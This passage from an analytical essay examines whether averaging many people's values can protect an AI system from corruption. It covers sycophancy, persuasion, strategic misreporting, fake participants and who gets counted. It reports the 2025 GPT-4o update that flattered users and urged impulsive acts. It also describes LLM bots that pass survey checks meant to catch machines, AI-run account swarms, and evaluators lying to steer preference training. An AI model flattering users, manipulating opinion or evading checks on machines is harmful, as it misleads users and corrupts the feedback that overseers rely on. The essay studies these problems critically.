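A constant bias could come from a model update. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

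OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

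Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

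No single user could have caused this. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, so one person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down carried almost no weight. But people tend to like agreement, so their feedback erred in the same direction. More feedback then made the wrong result more certain, as adding jurors does when jurors are more often wrong than right.

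The episode is weaker evidence about values than about feedback. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and user ratings were only one of several changes. The company did not claim that the update had altered anyone's values in the few days it was available. Users were also approving of replies in the moment, and might have judged sycophancy differently if asked to write a rule about it. The company caught the problem quickly because the sycophancy was crude. A lean of two points on the river scale would probably have escaped the expert testers too.

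### How much the influence could build up

Most effects of AI persuasion fade, though much of the alarm about it depends on effects that last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with human experts, typically ten months after their conversations. They found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, AI had raised far more money for a children's charity than professional fundraisers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

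Fading can be added to the drift model. Suppose that in each round people also move a fraction β of the way back to the values they would have had without the AI. The average then stops rising once it is

αb/β

points too high. If the effect in the follow-up faded at a steady rate, about 18% of what was left disappeared each month. Taking a round to be a month, β is 0.18, and with α = 0.05 and b = 2 the average never rises by more than about 0.6 points. This is a strong reply to the prediction of limitless drift. For people who consult an AI all day, α might be nearer 0.5, which would raise the limit to about 5.6 points.

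The reply could be weaker still for two reasons. The effects of persuasion seem to fade quickly at first and slowly later, since more than half of GPT-4o's effect had gone after one month in the 2025 study, so the small part that lasts might accumulate beyond these limits. People also return to their old views partly because the friends, books and newspapers around them have not changed. If those have changed too, or if someone has grown up with the AI, there may be no unaffected opinion to return to.

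People's limited exposure to AI persuasion is a better reason not to fear propaganda than not to fear assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's political argument. A campaign also has to find its audience, and platforms can block it, whereas people choose to use an assistant, often daily. The writing experiments suggest that an assistant's bias can shift users' views while they are doing something else.

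Rival models might pull people in different directions. In the voter experiments, models moved people towards whichever candidate they argued for, so opposing campaigns could partly cancel. How well this works for accidental biases depends on how evenly people divide their time. Suppose each model has an independent bias with variance τ², and that its influence is proportional to its share s of the time people spend with AI. The variance of the average bias is then

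τ²Σs²

so the public is as well protected as if it divided its time equally among 1/Σs² models. OpenAI claimed in 2026 that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, a share of 80%. Since 0.8² is 0.64, the effective number of models would be at most 1.6, however many small rivals there were. The claim comes from a company with a reason to stress its lead, and it leaves out AI inside other products. But rivals also learn from similar text by similar methods, so their biases are unlikely to be independent, and the true protection could be lower still.

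The most hopeful reply is that a shared push can be good. In experiments, AI has talked people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. If most people already want 10 points too much water for farms because of a false belief about rivers, an AI that corrects the belief could reduce c itself. People would presumably welcome the correction on informed reflection, so it would not count as corruption. In the comparison with human experts, some models were also more accurate on average than the people they competed with, although others were much less accurate.

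But listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Whether a widely used model corrects shared errors or adds to them therefore depends mostly on the people who build and instruct it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone has equal access to a supplier's models, the supplier could decide which positions they will argue for. A developer in that position could ask a billion people about their values and receive answers that partly reflect its own.

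## Misreported values and counterfeit participants

The calculations so far assume that every participant is a real person who answers honestly. Anyone who wants a different result has a reason to lie about their values or add fake participants, and people with bad values may be the most willing to do so.

### Exaggeration

Suppose three people want farms to take 40%, 50% and 60% of the river's water. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 50%. The third person can answer 90% instead, which raises the mean to (40 + 50 + 90)/3 = 60%, the share she wants. The same lie doesn't change the median, because 50% is still the middle answer. She could move the median only by answering below 50%, which would take it further from 60%.

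A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their values. For questions like this one the median is strategyproof and the mean is not. (This is separate from the median's high breakdown point, which concerns bad answers of any origin.)

One liar in a group of 1,000 can move the mean by at most 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. But exaggerating carries no penalty, so many people may do it. Suppose 700 people want 60 and 300 want 20. If everyone answers honestly, the mean is 48. If only the 300 exaggerate, by answering 0, the mean falls to 42. If the 700 then respond by answering about 86, the mean rises to 60, which is exactly what the majority wants and also the median of everyone's true preferences. When only some people exaggerate, they gain influence at the expense of those who answer honestly. If people with corrupted values lie more readily than others, the mean therefore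 gives them more than their share of influence.

### When a truthful rule exists

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that use people's rankings of the options to pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. Under every other rule, people can sometimes gain by lying, for example by ranking a lesser evil above a favourite that has no chance of winning. This is a problem for the dilution argument, because aggregation is meant to avoid dictatorship.

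The theorem doesn't apply to the median because people don't rank points on a scale in just any order. Someone who wants 60 will normally prefer 50 to 40. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a 2022 survey, describes Hervé Moulin's 1980 proof that, for such preferences, the strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike are generalised medians. These rules add some fixed answers to people's own and take the median of them all. With three people, adding fixed answers of 0 and 100 gives the ordinary median, while adding two 0s gives the lowest of the three people's answers. Generalised medians also resist groups who coordinate their lies.

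Values have many dimensions, however. The builders of an AI system might ask how much candour, kindness and privacy people want from it. If people's preferences are single-peaked in the appropriate multidimensional sense, the builders can take a separate median for each quality. According to *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* (2026), only rules that take a generalised median on each dimension are strategyproof and treat everyone alike.

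Taking a separate median for each item stops working when more of one item means less of another. If three people are dividing a budget among three services, and each wants to spend all of it on a different service, the median for every service is zero and the rule spends nothing.

In *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, Chen and Wang (2026) prove a more general result about trade-offs. Suppose the possible policies form a disc of radius 1, and Ann cares only about how far east the policy lies and Ben only about how far north. A fair choice on the edge of the disc is north-east, where each of them scores 0.71. If the rule finds this point by averaging the directions people ask for and going to the edge in that direction, Ann can gain by claiming to want a direction somewhat south of east, at (0.8, −0.6). The rule then picks (0.89, 0.45), which raises her score to 0.89 and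 lowers Ben's to 0.45.

Chen and Wang show that a more sophisticated rule does not solve the problem, because a rule that must choose a point on the edge and respect unanimous agreement is strategyproof only if one fixed person always decides. Averaging people's favourite points without going to the edge is strategyproof in their model, but here it gives (0.5, 0.5), where Ann and Ben each score 0.5, almost 30% less than they could have had.

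Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's answers. Each person in effect pulls on it with the same force, however far away they are. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) shows that no minority can move this point wherever they like, but that a single liar can still gain, in rare arrangements by an unlimited factor. They do this by shifting their answer towards the question that divides everyone else most. If everyone does the same, reported opinion becomes more polarised than real opinion, and the rule ends up ignoring the other questions. For large groups whose members answer independently, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a limit on the gain that depends on how opinions are spread.

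### Evaluators who want to steer a model

Preference training has the same problem, because replies have many qualities and evaluators can lie about any of them. Existing methods of combining feedback mostly assume that evaluators are honest, as *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows what a dishonest evaluator can achieve. In one example, two evaluators compare two replies that differ in two qualities, here called brevity and warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on each, and reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. One evaluator cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B of 0.75, so the model learns to give A. But if the first evaluator pretends to dislike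 warmth as much as he likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and the model learns to give B. His own benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other evaluator's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single liar can destroy almost all the benefit to the group by feigning a strong view about a quality that nobody cares about.

Preventing such lies altogether can mean losing most of the benefit of the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k evaluators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of that benefit. With 1,000 evaluators, the guarantee is at most 0.1%. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either obey one fixed evaluator or choose between two fixed outcomes. If it obeys one evaluator, it may satisfy only her when another policy would have satisfied nearly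 everyone. This is a worst case, and a method could do much better where evaluators broadly agree.

They therefore propose a method that tolerates a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each evaluator values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates the data allow. If there are d qualities and each evaluator makes n comparisons, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

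√(d/n)

so four times as many comparisons halve it. The shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

As the group grows, the first term shrinks but the second grows. If the number of evaluators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term steady. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a huge crowd in which each person answers a few questions, which is where the dilution argument is strongest. The guarantee also requires that the model can adjust each quality independently, which rules out trade-offs like Ann and Ben's.

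*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate vote for every choice between two replies. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, and exaggeration achieves nothing because the vote records only which side a person takes. In one version, the system picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would do. One corrupted person among 1,000 would then decide one choice in 1,000, and a corrupted fifth of the population would decide a fifth of the choices.

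They also show that ordinary preference training comes close to such voting if evaluators choose consistently and the comparisons in training match those the model later faces. This is compatible with the earlier result from Kleine Buening and colleagues, because the methods found open to manipulation there estimate how strongly each evaluator feels. But the second condition is hard to meet, since a deployed language model composes its reply from a vast number of possibilities instead of choosing between two.

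Ignoring strength of feeling can also let a large majority with a faint preference override a few people who care intensely. In theory the resulting loss has no limit, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies.

Developers could also pay evaluators for honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for questions without a checkable answer. One of them, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Such schemes may work on evaluators who mainly want the fee, but they are unlikely to deter a company that would profit from changing how an AI system treats a billion users.

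Another option is to have a computer search for a rule under which people gain little by lying. During training, one part of the program looks for lies that would benefit the person telling them, and another adjusts the rule to remove that benefit. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a weak search misses some of these lies, so a rule can seem to remove the incentive to lie until somebody searches harder.

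### Reading behaviour or minds

If an AI system inferred people's values from their behaviour instead of asking them, people would have a reason to change their behaviour to influence it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect activists, companies and politicians to feed algorithms fabricated behaviour wherever this is easy. Faking behaviour usually takes more effort than giving a false answer, which discourages some people from doing it. A farmer who wants to seem to need more water may have to pump it all summer, whereas ticking a higher number takes a second. But this favours people who have the resources to keep up the pretence.

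People could not misreport their values to a system that read them directly from their brains, but they could still change the values themselves. Under the mean, the woman who wants 60 would get it if she sincerely came to want 90. Few people would change their own values to shift the result, but a political movement might raise its children to hold extreme views. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to change one's own values along with the incentive to lie. If no answer would get the woman a better result by her present values, no change in her own values would either, though she would still gain by changing other people's.

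### Answers given out of fear

People also misreport their values to protect themselves, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because people fear how their neighbours, employers or government will react to their answers, whatever the AI system does with them. Since people in one place tend to fear the same authorities, their errors are skewed in the same direction and averaging doesn't cancel them out.

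Kuran's work also helps explain why falsified opinion can change suddenly. Ten villagers might all privately oppose their headman but differ in how many others must speak out before they will. If the first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, everyone ends up speaking out. But if the second villager is slightly more timid and also waits for two others, only the first speaks. A survey then finds 10% opposition instead of 100%, although private opinion is the same. Kuran used a model of this kind to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then collapsed within months.

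He also argued that views people hide for long enough tend to fade, because the young never hear the case for them. False reporting can then turn into shared corruption, which would appear even in a survey that everyone answered honestly.

Keeping answers secret helps if people trust the secrecy. That trust is hard for someone living under a government that could seize a developer's records. A machine that read minds would learn what people want even if they were too frightened to say it, but they would have even more reason to fear the machine.

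### A trillion copies of one man

Lying lets people misuse the weight they already have, but they gain far more if they can multiply it. Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) is a short story in which Dr Evil does this to Yudkowsky's proposal. In 2045 a rival institute is a week away from launching an AI system that will follow humanity's extrapolated volition and weight everyone equally. Dr Evil can't build a competing system in time, but he can scan his own brain and store copies of it. A trillion copies would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. He gives each copy a unique experience in case the system counts identical copies as one person. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, so he compresses them, which saves enough space because they are nearly identical.

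Some readers doubted that the plan would work. One suggested that Dr Evil, being human, might on reflection want to undo the trick. Another replied that the safe assumption is that he would still be evil. Someone else pointed out that a trillion copies who each want to rule would be rivals. That rivalry would defeat a Dr Evil who wants to hold power personally, but not one who wants the world shaped to his taste and doesn't mind which copy is in charge.

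Readers who thought Dr Evil's plan to copy himself would work proposed several repairs. The simplest is a cut-off date, so that the system counts only people who were alive before copying was possible. One commenter asked why it would be fair to use the population of 2000 rather than that of 1900, since some groups grew much faster than others in between and Dr Evil has only done the same thing more quickly. Any date is somewhat arbitrary, but it would still stop him from gaining influence by copying himself. It would not stop him from gaining influence by killing people who disagree with him, unless the system could also work out what the dead had valued.

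A second suggestion was to count all possible human minds, so that making or killing people changes nothing. Dai replied that somebody would have to define a human mind. Designers who count every mind close enough to a typical example can get whatever result they like by choosing the example. If they instead use the average of existing people, Dr Evil's copies shift the average. Another commenter suspected that the space of possible minds contains an opposite for every mind, in which case their wishes might cancel.

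Someone else proposed ignoring any deliberate change in the number of people. A critic answered that nobody intends to count the descendants the Carthaginians would have had if Rome had not destroyed them. The proposer then narrowed the rule to changes meant to influence the AI system, and compared it to the law that disinherits an heir who murders another heir. The narrower rule deals with Dr Evil but not with an innocent case that another reader had raised. In that case, a scientist who has never heard of the system splits himself into trillions of copies to test hypotheses, and the system happens to launch during his experiment.

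The remaining fix is to give similar minds less weight. The formula for the effective number of people in a crowd does this. If the copies' errors are perfectly correlated, a trillion copies count as one person. But the formula would also reduce the weight of millions of people who sincerely agree. One reader compared it to an election with one vote per party, and another noted that it would give great weight to the insane and little to uniform cultures. Both are right about fairness, but extra copies of one mind don't help cancel errors, so a rule that is good at removing corruption may be a bad way to share power.

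Weighting minds by their characteristics also brings back the incentive for people to change themselves. When someone suggested basing a mind's weight on how it is physically built, another reader asked whether people would then risk their sanity to gain influence by turning themselves into simpler minds with similar aims.

A system that always gets honest answers would not be safe either. One commenter suggested asking everyone which ways of weighting people are fair. Another imagined a copy of Dr Evil answering that it is fair for him to rule the universe, and honestly believing it because he is evil.

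One reader preferred to drop aggregation and have the system follow the builder's own values, arguing that a builder who wants to consult everybody must care about other people. This would defeat Dr Evil by returning to a single controller.

### Counterfeits that already exist

Fake participants are easy to invent, even though nobody can copy a person yet. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office reported that nearly 18 million of these were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million for repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A single college student had submitted about 7.7 million against it, under invented names. By luck, these two sets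 nearly cancelled out, but fake comments still outnumbered genuine ones by more than four to one.

Those comments were crude, and many repeated the same text. Language models can now produce a new, plausible answer each time. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes a program that answers online surveys while posing as an invented person with a consistent background. The program passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch machines and careless people, and each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have been enough to change the leading candidate in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

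At that price, the farming company from the earlier example no longer needs to bribe anyone. Suppose 1,000 honest people have views spread evenly along the river scale. To move the mean from 50 to 90, the company needs 4,000 fake people who answer 100, which would cost $200. To move the median to 90, it needs only 800, which would cost $40. Bribing all 1,000 people would have cost £5 million.

Fake people can also influence real ones. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a January 2026 article in *Science*, warns of large groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the replies they get. By making an opinion look popular, they could persuade some people to adopt it and others to keep quiet, as the villagers did. The article mainly describes what such systems could do, rather than measuring what they have done. If it is right,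 removing every fake respondent from a survey would not remove the AI accounts' effect on the real respondents.

Near-copies among the replies can distort preference training even when the evaluators are genuine and honest. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer reply A to reply B, and the developer adds B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Everyone prefers B to B′, and the same 60% prefer A to B′. Under the ideal conditions that Halpern and colleagues describe, the reward model ranks each reply by its average success against a random candidate. If a reply's comparison with itself counts as a tie, A succeeds 57% of the time and B 63%, so B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind. This can happen by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

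### Proof of personhood

The usual remedy for fake participants is proof of personhood, evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed that trusted organisations issue each person one credential, which the holder could use online without revealing who they are. An issuer might check official documents or meet people face to face. A company called World scans people's irises to establish personhood.

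If proof of personhood works, it restores the cost of buying influence, because the farming company has to find and pay real people instead of inventing them for five cents each. But someone with no interest in the river might rent out their credential for a few pounds, much less than it would cost to change their mind. The credential also shows only that a person exists, not that they wrote the answer. A genuine member of a survey panel could collect the fees while a program like Westwood's answers the surveys.

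Credential issuers would also be powerful. A government issuer could invent citizens or deny credentials to a minority, and people with good reason to fear that government may not believe their answers are anonymous. The method also offers little help with Dr Evil, whose copies might really be persons. Credentials cannot settle whether those copies should then have a vote.

A developer may not need credentials for everybody, because averaging over 1,000 people is enough to remove most of the independent error, and a developer can meet that many people in person. If it draws their names at random from a population register instead of inviting volunteers, an outsider can't add fake participants without corrupting the register or the draw. The people drawn can still lie or be too afraid to answer honestly, but each is real and answers only once.

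## Who is counted, and with what weight

A random draw from a population register keeps out fake participants, but somebody has to choose the register. Suppose 400 farmers and 600 townspeople live in the river's valley, and another 1,000 people live on the coast and catch fish that need the river's water. On average, the farmers want farms to take 80% of the summer flow, the townspeople 40% and the coastal people 30%. The overall average is 56% if the developer consults everyone in the valley, and 43% if it also consults everyone on the coast.

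Both figures could come from honest people with uncorrupted values, so averaging more answers won't close the gap between them. That gap is 13 points, larger than the 10-point shift in the mean caused by a corrupted fifth of the population. The franchise, meaning the set of people or beings whose values count, determines v̄ itself. If flattery from farmers has corrupted the designer, he can give them more water by leaving the coast out of the count, without changing anyone's answer.

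### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that society has no single overall view for an AI system to find. The result depends on three decisions that the system's designers must make: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to identify those values), and aggregation (how to combine them).

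How values are measured can matter as much as whose values are counted. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would waste energy, while one that followed her views on how people ought to drive would save it, and either could be said to follow her values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means giving the future no value at all. Much of this variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates.

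Baum argues that any procedure for deciding who is counted, and with what weight, has to start with some set of participants and some way of consulting them, even if the decision is left to the AI system or the public. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum also distinguishes between consulting many people because they deserve a say in what affects them and consulting them because crowds get better results. The second reason requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, since the crowd would otherwise be judging its own results. The dilution argument relies mostly on this second reason. Its standard is a population's uncorrupted opinion, which still depends on which population the designer has in mind.

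### The boundary problem

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of deciding who has standing. A group can't vote on who belongs to it without an electorate, and a vote on that electorate would need another one. Frederick Whelan, whom Arrhenius quotes in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, wrote that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes over boundaries, because democracy is a method for making group decisions and so presupposes the group. On Irish unification, for example, a unionist may want only Northern Ireland to vote, while a nationalist may want the whole island to vote. Both can be sincere democrats, and each can accuse the other of rigging the result.

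The best-known answer is the all-affected principle. As Fung and Gray (2024) put it in *The All-Affected Principle*, if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. This would give the coastal people a say over the river. But whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. If the valley takes little water, the decision may hardly affect the people on the coast.

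Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. This objection matters less for an AI system powerful enough to affect the whole world, since its designers may want to include everyone anyway.

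Another objection is that the principle also excludes people. Taken literally, it would deny a vote on slavery to anyone whose own interests slavery didn't affect, even though those people have the least to gain from defending it.

A rival principle gives the vote to everyone subject to the resulting laws. It would leave out people on the coast if the valley's laws don't apply there. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties, and that the all-affected principle has to supplement it.

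### Starting with everyone alive

Yudkowsky proposed starting with the human beings who exist now. Humanity's extrapolated volition could later rewrite the system that had consulted it, for example to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, so the programmers would not have to get the choice of who is counted right for all time.

Arbital gives three replies to people who would include all mammals from the start.

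1. Including mammals might be a moral mistake, and it would be hard to undo. If it is right, people's extrapolated volitions will do it anyway.
2. Caring about animals doesn't commit anyone to following their extrapolated wishes. Those wishes might turn out to include ruling over other animals that suffer.
3. People who want to protect animals can use their own share of influence to do so. Animals aren't among those who could oppose the project if it left them out, so they are not part of the obvious compromise.

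The page acknowledges that the first two replies would equally justify the builders in consulting only themselves, since they could include everyone else later if that turned out to be right, and other people's volitions might also contain something horrible. The case for consulting anyone beyond the builders therefore depends mostly on the third reply, which also explains why the proposal leaves out the dead and any distant civilisations.

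Political power is an odd test of who counts in a procedure meant to protect people from the powerful, and the proposal applies it inconsistently, since it also counts infants and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. According to the page, ignoring them would be unkind and might offend their relatives, they will live in the future the system shapes, and including them keeps the boundary simple. But many animals will live in that future too, and many people would be offended if they were ignored. Of these reasons, only simplicity clearly favours stopping at humans.

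The set of living people is not neutral, because past killing affected who is in it, as Baum points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024). He argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, many more people alive today would probably share the high value that Indigenous cultures tend to place on nature and future generations.

The promise to extend the franchise later depends on the first electorate to keep it. If everyone who can vote shares a prejudice against those who can't, they may never correct the error. Yudkowsky recognised that a selfish majority might even shrink the franchise by voting to count only themselves.

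### Children, future people, animals and digital minds

About a quarter of all people are under 15. Baum notes that leaving them out could tilt a system's values, since young people tend, for example, to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Parents may protect their children's interests but don't always share their values. Counting infants is harder. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so a system that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn it into a kind of super-infant. To avoid this, someone else has to decide what sort of person the infant should become.

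Baum observes that future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive, because the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, yet people tend to care less about the future than about the present. The present generation may use up what future people need before they can vote. Someone could vote on their behalf, but the designers would have to choose that person.

The present electorate can also prevent new kinds of voters from existing. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing humans. If an AI system followed that opinion, enhanced people might never exist to object to it. It isn't obvious that this wrongs anyone, since it would be strange to give possible beings a vote on whether they should exist.

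For animals, the main alternative to Yudkowsky's franchise is Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed in 2023. It would directly take into account all sentient beings, including animals and any future digital minds that can feel. Moret argued that this would greatly reduce the risk of a superintelligent system causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

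Arbital answers such worries by arguing that few people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence had made everyone rich, so even a small minority who strongly opposed the harm should be able to stop it. This is plausible if most people are indifferent and the system gives extra weight to strong feelings. Moret's proposal would protect animals even if neither were true. Baum's example of robots on factory farms shows why this could matter. If the robots learn only from the managers, they may treat the animals worse than human workers do, because some workers feel sympathy.

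Designers don't know what it is like to be a cow, so they would have to make large assumptions to work out its values. Its interests are easier to identify. A cow with an infected hoof is clearly in pain, even if nobody can say how it would want society to be run. Counting interests does require designers to decide what is good for the cow, and aggregation was meant to keep them from making that kind of judgment. But "pain is bad for cows" is a much safer judgment than most. Designers would also have to decide how much each animal counts, because animals far outnumber people and would outweigh them if every individual counted equally.

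Digital minds are a more serious problem for Moret's proposal. Baum thinks it would be unjust to deny them a vote merely because they might outnumber humans, and compares doing so to apartheid. But besides the danger that digital minds could be copied, whoever trains them largely determines what they value. If a developer trained a million of them and then asked for their opinions, the answers would mostly reflect the developer's own views. Counting only their interests would not fully solve this, since a developer could also build minds that need whatever the developer wants.

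### Stakes and strength of feeling

Designers also have to decide how much each participant counts. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that a person's vote on a decision should be proportional to how much it affects them. Suppose three people vote on three proposals, and each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one. With votes weighted by stakes, all three pass if each supporter has more at stake than the two opponents combined, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

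Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose instead that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. Someone with property in two countries could cast a fraction of a vote in each. Angell and Huseby reply that "one person, one vote" is fair only when people have roughly equal stakes.

An obvious objection to weighting by stake is that the rich would get more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby answer that losing a place central to their way of life can matter more to a few poor people than a large sum matters to a billionaire. They add that control over one's life is worth more to people who have little of it. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones.

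But someone has to measure the stakes, and the designer's values can affect the result here too. If the designers of the river survey decide that farmers and coastal people each have three times as much at stake as townspeople, the average is about 44. If they overlook the fish and triple only the farmers' weight, it is about 54.

Weighting by strength of feeling can protect a small group that cares intensely. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. But corruption can make people more passionate as well as more mistaken, and anyone can claim to feel strongly. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one driver thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, each could claim infinite weight, and a designer who limits those weights will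 misrepresent both drivers.

Unequal weights also reduce the protection that comes from averaging. As with people's time divided unevenly among rival AI models, if person i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the group is worth

1 / Σwᵢ²

independent people with equal votes.

### When a few people supply most of the data

Weights can become unequal without anyone choosing them. Developers who use preference training usually pool all the comparisons and ignore who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, such training resembles letting a randomly picked evaluator decide each question. In that case, an evaluator's chance of being picked equals their share of the comparisons on that question.

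Suppose 1,000 people make 100,000 comparisons, and that 50 of them, or 5%, make half. Each of the 50 makes 1,000 comparisons and has 1% of the weight. Each of the other 950 makes about 53 and has about 0.05%, so a heavy contributor counts 19 times as much as anyone else. The sum of the squared weights is

50 × 0.01² + 950 × (0.5/950)² ≈ 0.0053

and the 1,000 people are worth about 190. Their independent errors leave an error in the result about 2.3 times as large as it would be with equal weights.

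That loss is tolerable, because recruiting more people reduces it. A million participants with the same imbalance would be as informative as about 190,000 with equal weights. The imbalance does much more harm if the heavy contributors differ from everyone else. Suppose the same weights apply to the river survey, where the heavy contributors want 70 on average and the others want 50. The average is 51 with equal weights but 60 with these, and recruiting more people in the same proportions would not change that.

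Such a difference could easily arise. If a developer pays people per comparison, those who do the most may be those who most need the money or take the least care. If it learns from users' ratings, its most enthusiastic users count most. Any corruption that heavy contributors share also gets extra weight. If all 50 chose the worse of two replies, the other 950 could at best tie with them, even if they were unanimous.

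The simplest remedy is to divide the weight of each comparison by the total number of comparisons that person made. Everyone then counts equally, but one person's single careless click can matter as much as another's thousand careful judgments. A developer could compromise by capping the number of comparisons it uses from each person. Both remedies require the developer to record who made each comparison. The developer also has to check the balance on each topic, because three people may have made every comparison on one topic even if everyone's total weight is equal.

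### A designer who may not name himself

Yudkowsky's rule that advice may not name the adviser bars a designer from writing "count my friends twice". He can only propose general principles such as "count everyone alive", which seem to leave little room for his own preferences.

He might still try several principles and keep the one whose results he liked. Yudkowsky called this gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. He would allow programmers about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). But bits measure how many options someone chose from, not how much they differ. Whether to include the coast and whether to count animals are both one-bit decisions, and the coast decision moves the river policy by 13 points.

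A general principle can also favour particular people without naming them. A designer who sides with the farmers could propose counting everyone whose income depends on irrigation, which would move the policy to 80. A commenter on the Arbital page imagined Carol, who is rich and wants to weight people by their current influence, and Evelyn, who has many children and wants to count future generations. Baum warns that designers could work out which defensible option suits them best and adopt it for that self-serving reason. Other people could not detect the motive from the option itself.

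Arbital also describes a safeguard in which the system would first extrapolate what everyone wants, and then let the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the system would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. After a second rejection, it would shut down. This might stop a cruel majority, and the contributors could not rewrite the outcome in their own favour. But it gives the people who built the system a veto, and the rule singles them out as clearly as a list of names would.

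Deleting names works best against a designer who knows he is being selfish. A designer whose values have become corrupted may sincerely believe the farmers' principle is the fairest, and he would recommend it even if he had no farm.

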